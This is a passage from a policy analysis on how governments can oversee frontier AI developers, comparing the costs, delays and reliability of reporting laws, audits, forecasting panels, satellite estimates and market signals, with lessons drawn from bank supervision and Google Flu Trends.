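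Forecasting panels are harder to manipulate than small markets because nobody can buy extra influence on a panel, whereas one rich trader could outweigh everybody else in a small market. If 34 of 339 experts agreed to give absurdly high answers, the median would move only to about the 56th percentile of the honest answers. But a panel's organisers choose its members, so an overseer would need to know who they are and who pays them.

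## What each source costs and whether they work better together

An overseer with a limited budget has to weigh what a source reveals against its monetary cost and other drawbacks. A source can expose a company's secrets, provide information too late, or lead inspectors to companies that have done nothing wrong.

### Money

In August 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated that the bill would cost the state's Department of Justice about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight lawyers, analysts and other staff. The estimate doesn't include costs to the Office of Emergency Services, because legislators only later changed the bill to have companies report to that office instead of the Attorney General.

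In the proposed budget for 2026–27, the governor requested $618,000 and two positions for the Office, and $2.2 million and eight positions for the Department of Justice, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The total is about $2.8 million and ten positions. If six large developers each sent a summary of internal risks every quarter, the Office's two employees would have 24 to read each year. They could manage that, but they would have little time to check the summaries against the companies' own records.

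New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires large developers to share the cost of running the state's AI office and bars them from developing or operating a frontier model in New York unless they pay. If six developers equally split costs as large as California's, each would pay about $470,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold.

These estimates leave out what developers spend on compliance. Supporters of SB 53 called its demands on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in a letter that appears in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That is plausible for safety frameworks, which the major developers were already publishing, but less plausible for a legal duty to investigate and report an accident within 15 days. Vague rules add to the cost because companies have to pay lawyers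 to interpret them. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that New York's original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's, so developers should be able to reuse much of their paperwork.

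An outside assessment can cost less than a reporting system. METR's work at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. That would cost about $160,000 at the rate of roughly $300,000 that California budgeted for each position at its emergency office, although people who can assess frontier models may command higher salaries. All the figures in this table except California's are rough calculations.

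| Source | What the money buys | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting law | Ten state employees | $2.8 million a year |
| Outside assessment | Half a person-year at one company | $160,000 each time |
| Expert panel | 339 experts at $2,000 each | $678,000 a year |
| Subsidised market | 50 yes-or-no questions, with Hanson's *b* set at 10,000 | At most $347,000 |
| AI forecasts | 200 questions every week | $14,600 a year |
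| Satellite analysis | Two analysts | $600,000 a year |
| Bond yields | Published prices | Nothing |

The panel figure leaves out prizes and the organisers' salaries, and the satellite figure leaves out the images. An agency could avoid most of the satellite cost by using Epoch AI's published estimates, as long as Epoch AI kept producing them and covered the sites the agency cared about.

One of each source in the table would cost about $4.6 million. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about an eighth of a megawatt of AI data centre capacity, and OpenAI's site at Abilene has well over 1,000 megawatts. A government could easily afford all these sources, so a lack of skilled staff or of access to companies is more likely than money to limit what it learns.

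### Secrecy and delay

Sharing information outside the company also burdens developers, and California's legislators reduced that burden before they passed SB 53. The July 2025 version would have required large developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year. The final law has no audit requirement and, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature, replaced the published assessments with confidential summaries for the state. The Department of Justice asked for slightly more money to enforce the final law than it had expected to need for the July version. The changes therefore seem to have spared developers expense and exposure without saving the state money, while the public lost two sources of information.

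New York's law offers a compromise that requires little extra work. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years. Readers can then see where something is missing, and an investigator with the power to demand the full version should still be able to find what was removed.

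Delay matters most when the facts change quickly. If the software tasks that AI agents can complete keep doubling in length every seven months, they will be more than three times as long after a year. The state of New York should receive a report of an accident there in January 2027 within 72 hours, but its first public summary is not due until January 2028. Outside analysts can estimate a quarter's chip shipments within weeks, and anyone can look up bond yields the same day.

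### Inspectors and investors at American banks

Bank supervision allows a direct comparison of inspections and market prices. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, inspects *bank holding companies*, which own banks, about once a year. In the 1990s its inspectors gave each company a confidential rating from 1 (strong) to 5 (very poor). Between inspections, supervisors relied partly on quarterly accounts, which became widely available about 60 days after the quarter ended. They could also watch share and bond prices.

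Krainer and Lopez, in *How Might Financial Market Information Be Used for Supervisory Purposes?*, studied share prices around 813 inspections between 1990 and 1999, adjusting for movements in the stock market and short-term interest rates. From a year before the inspection to three months after it, shares in companies that inspectors downgraded did 15% worse than expected on average. Shares in upgraded companies did 13% better, and shares in companies with unchanged ratings did about 1% worse. The shortfall was already statistically significant ten months before a downgrade. Bond investors were also demanding about one percentage point more in yearly interest by the time of a downgrade.

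These averages make prices look more useful than they were, because the researchers already knew which companies the inspectors had downgraded, and a supervisor would not. Krainer and Lopez built two forecasting models to test what prices add. One used only supervisors' own data, such as bad loans, earnings, capital and the previous rating, and the other added share and bond prices. A year ahead, the first model predicted the exact rating in 68% of 2,940 inspections and the second in 67%. Prices had moved before ratings changed, but supervisors' data apparently contained most of the same information.

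But the two models did not catch all the same downgrades. The next table shows what supervisors would have gained by also using the warnings from the model with prices.

| Time before the inspection | Increase in downgrades caught | Extra correct warnings compared with extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9% | 1 to 4 |
| 9 months | 38% | 5 to 2 |
| 6 months | 51% | 19 to 3 |
| 3 months | 37% | 4 to 1 |

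An early warning gives supervisors more time to act but is less reliable. Acting on warnings a year ahead, supervisors would have had to make four fruitless inspections for every extra downgrade they caught. Krainer and Lopez think this could well be worthwhile, because missing a troubled bank can be very expensive, but they had no cost figures. In their later paper, *Using Securities Market Information for Bank Supervisory Monitoring* (2008), prices again made little difference to overall accuracy but identified additional downgrades. Bond prices were more informative about banks close to default, and share prices about healthier ones.

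The comparison may be unfair to investors, because it judges their warnings by the inspectors' own ratings. If share prices fell because a bank was in trouble and the inspectors missed it, the warning would count as a false alarm. Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000), in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by testing whether market prices or supervisors' assessments better predicted banks' later performance. Share and bond prices were generally more accurate, except when supervisors had recently inspected the bank on site. In the 1998 version, Berger and colleagues wrote more tentatively that supervisors "may be more accurate" after a recent visit.

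The lesson about fresh inspections probably applies even more strongly to AI. A bank's loans can go bad within a year, but a developer may release several new models in that time. METR's findings at Anthropic in autumn 2026 could therefore be a poor guide to the company by the following summer. An agency that can afford only a few inspections a year could use cheaper signals to judge when an earlier inspection is out of date.

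The accuracy of bank share prices is much weaker evidence that share prices would reveal risks from AI. Bank shareholders lose money on the same bad loans that worry supervisors, so they have reason to look for them. If an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the developer. Even in banking, investors may care less about risks they expect someone else to pay for. A study that Krainer and Lopez review found that interest rates on bank bonds tracked risk more closely after 1991, when Congress signalled that it would be less willing to rescue large banks. Later research questioned this, finding that bond prices had reflected risk before 1991 too.

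Bank supervisors also had far more past cases to learn from than AI overseers have now. Krainer and Lopez had thousands of inspections, all graded on one scale, so they could count how often each warning was wrong. AI overseers have only a handful of outside assessments, which covered different questions, so they cannot yet calculate how many false alarms they would have to accept for each extra problem caught.

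### Google Flu Trends

Disease surveillance shows what can go wrong when a passive signal is used in place of an official count. Google Flu Trends used people's Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already estimated those visits, but its figures typically arrived about two weeks late. Google hoped to produce the same number sooner.

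Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points and kept the terms that matched best. With so many candidates, some were bound to match for reasons unrelated to flu. Searches about high-school basketball, for example, also rise in winter, and the engineers had to remove them by hand. The first version of Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual winter pattern.

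A revised version had the opposite problem. From August 2011 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Changes to Google's search engine were probably part of the cause, according to *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). Google had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a fever, so people may have searched for flu more often without being ill more often. Google made these changes to improve its product, not to mislead health officials.

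Lazer and colleagues also blame the engineers' decision not to use earlier CDC reports in their model. A simple projection from CDC figures was more accurate than Google's estimate, even when the figures were three weeks old. A combination of the two was the most accurate. The table gives the average error in estimates of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
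|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.49 |
| Projection from earlier CDC reports | 0.31 |
| Both together, corrected for Google's recent errors | 0.23 |

Adding Google's data to the CDC's cut the error by about a quarter, even though Google's data had performed worse alone. The search data were more up to date, and the CDC reports showed how far Google's recent estimates had been off. Much of the failure was avoidable because the CDC figures that could have corrected Google's estimates were already public.

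Signals about AI can drift in the same way when a data centre operator changes its cooling system or a developer reorganises its safety staff, even if neither is trying to hide anything.

Correcting for drift is harder in AI because official figures are scarce. The CDC publishes flu figures every week, while California will publish its incident summary only once a year. If each large developer had to report its computing power even once a year, analysts could compare the figures with their satellite estimates and correct wrong assumptions before estimating the following months. They could apply some of the same corrections to sites in China, where no such reports are available.

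The strong performance of old CDC reports carries over less well to AI. Flu returns every winter and usually rises and falls over several weeks, so last month's figures are a good guide to this month's. AI has no seasonal pattern, and a new training method could produce a sudden jump that old reports would not help predict.

### When is information worth buying?

A regulator can combine the price of information with the cost of mistakes in a single calculation. To use invented figures, suppose a new AI model has a 10% chance of a serious problem that would cause $100 million of harm. The regulator can prevent the harm by requiring safeguards that cost $20 million.

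Without any information, the regulator should do nothing. The expected harm is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million, which is less than the safeguards cost. The safeguards are worth requiring only if the chance of a problem is above 20%.

Now suppose she can buy a *screen* based on passive signals for $100,000. It flags 60% of models that have the problem and 20% of those that do not. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the problem. The screen flags 60 of them, along with 180 of the 900 without it. A flagged model therefore has a 25% chance of having the problem (60 out of 240), which is just enough to justify the safeguards.

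An audit is more accurate, catching 95% of problems and wrongly flagging only 5% of safe models, but it costs $3 million. The regulator can audit every model, or screen them all first and audit only the flagged models. This table gives the average cost per model in millions of dollars.

| Approach | Information | Safeguards | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
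| Screen only | 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Audit every model | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Screen, then audit flagged models | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

Auditing every model is slightly cheaper overall than auditing only the flagged ones. It prevents far more harm, but it costs more in audits and unnecessary safeguards. The two approaches cost the same when an audit costs about $3.2 million. If an audit cost $6 million, auditing every model would cost $9.3 million on average, while auditing only the flagged ones would cost $7.2 million.

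A screen too weak to justify safeguards can still help a regulator choose which models to audit. Suppose the screen wrongly flags 30% of safe models instead of 20%. A flagged model then has only an 18% chance of a problem, so the regulator would never require safeguards based on the screen alone. But if she audits the flagged models at $3 million each, the average total cost is $6.8 million, still well below the $10 million cost of having no information. Most passive signals about AI are weak in this way. For example, a cut in a developer's safety staff might justify a visit from the regulator, but it would not justify delaying the developer's model.

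The size of the possible harm matters even more than the price of an audit. Suppose a problem would cost $1 billion. A 10% chance of a problem is then an expected loss of $100 million, so a regulator with no information should require the $20 million safeguards for every model. The screen cannot change her decision, because even a model it doesn't flag has about a 5% chance of a problem, an expected loss of about $53 million. A model that passes an audit has only a 0.6% chance, an expected loss of about $6 million, so she can let it go ahead without the safeguards. Auditing every model at $3 million each then costs $10.8 million per model on average, compared with $20 million for always requiring safeguards.

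A regulator concerned with ordinary accidents can therefore save money by inspecting only developers whose passive signals look worrying. When a catastrophe is possible, normal signals should not be enough to exempt a developer from inspection, unless they are far more reliable than the ones in this example.

In practice, regulators would have to guess most of these figures. Nobody has measured how often any passive signal correctly identifies a dangerous AI model. The cost of intervention is also uncertain. For example, the 18-day withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 would have been a very expensive response to a false alarm. The calculation is still useful because regulators can vary their guesses and see which ones would change their decision.

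### Combining signals without counting one twice

Sarma and colleagues argue that comparing several imperfect signals is more useful than searching for one definitive measure. If very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s, they write, yearly assessments will be too slow to inform decisions. They propose that overseers follow several indicators continuously, as financial traders do. These include the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, scores on private tests, and AI researchers' reports of how much AI helps them.

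They also want governments to decide in advance which findings would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI systems completing weeks-long software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. An outside evaluator could test a released model for the first. But evidence of the second would have to come from developers' own figures, such as the one Anthropic publishes on work that AI completes with little supervision, and a company can stop publishing such figures at any time.

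The case for combining signals is that they can mislead for different reasons. If test scores, staff surveys and chip counts all indicated that progress had sped up, an overseer could be more confident than after seeing any one of them, because the same mistake would be unlikely to affect all three.

That confidence disappears if the signals share a source. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power starts from capacity figures that OpenAI published. If OpenAI reported the same capacity to a regulator, a match with Epoch AI's estimate would be almost no evidence that the report was accurate. But the permit and the satellite photograph of Google's data centre in Omaha were separate evidence of its cooling capacity, because a false figure in the permit would not have changed the size of the fans in the photograph.

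The calculation in the audit example assumed that the auditor's mistakes were independent of the screen's. Suppose instead that the auditor relies on much of the same material as the screen, and so wrongly confirms half of the safe models that the screen flags, rather than 5%. The cost of screening first and then auditing rises from $6.4 million to $8.1 million, not much less than the $8.9 million for the screen alone. The regulator still pays $3 million for each audit, but much of the information it provides repeats the screen's.

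Bank supervision has a subtler version of this problem. Krainer and Lopez describe research in which share prices reacted to changes in banks' supervisory ratings even though the ratings were confidential. Investors had somehow learned part of what the inspectors knew. A supervisor who saw a bank's share price fall after a poor inspection might mistake the fall for independent support for the inspectors' view, when the inspection had helped to cause it. The same could happen in AI if rumours of a bad safety assessment made a company's shares fall.

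Overseers can reduce this risk by recording the original source of each piece of evidence. They should also pay attention when sources that ought to agree do not. For example, OpenAI's memo to investors implied that Anthropic had considerably more computing power than Anthropic's cloud spending suggested. Averaging the two estimates would hide the disagreement. A regulator with legal powers could ask Anthropic for its actual capacity and learn which method to trust next time.

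### Choosing a source for the question

The best source for a question depends first on who knows the answer. If only the developer knows, as with the results of an unpublished safety test, the overseer has to get the information from the company or its staff. If suppliers, builders and utilities each know part of the answer, as with the size of a data centre, the overseer can piece it together from permits, accounts and photographs. If nobody knows yet, as with the number of serious accidents next year, an audit can't find the answer, so a panel or an AI forecasting system is more useful.

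Cooperation matters most when only the developer has the information. A willing company can quickly give assessors more than any reporting form requires, at little public expense. If a company is unwilling but subject to the law, the overseer needs compulsory powers and penalties large enough to change the company's behavior. If the company is in another country and will not cooperate, a rough satellite estimate may be the best evidence available.

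Expensive, thorough methods suit facts that change slowly. An overseer can inspect a company's system for reporting accidents once a year and expect the findings to stay roughly correct. The abilities of the company's best internal model may change within weeks, so the overseer also needs frequent, cheaper checks between yearly audits. These could be automated tests that the company must run on each new model, or an AI forecast that the overseer updates every week. A sudden change in either would be a reason to hold the next audit early.

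How much evidence an overseer demands before acting should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Asking a developer to explain an unusual job advertisement takes a few hours of staff time, so a weak signal is enough. Forcing the company to withdraw a model could cause large losses for it and its customers, so the overseer should normally have direct evidence from inside the company. But when waiting could allow a catastrophe, weaker evidence may justify a temporary restriction, as long as inspectors can start work immediately and the regulator lifts the restriction if they find nothing wrong.
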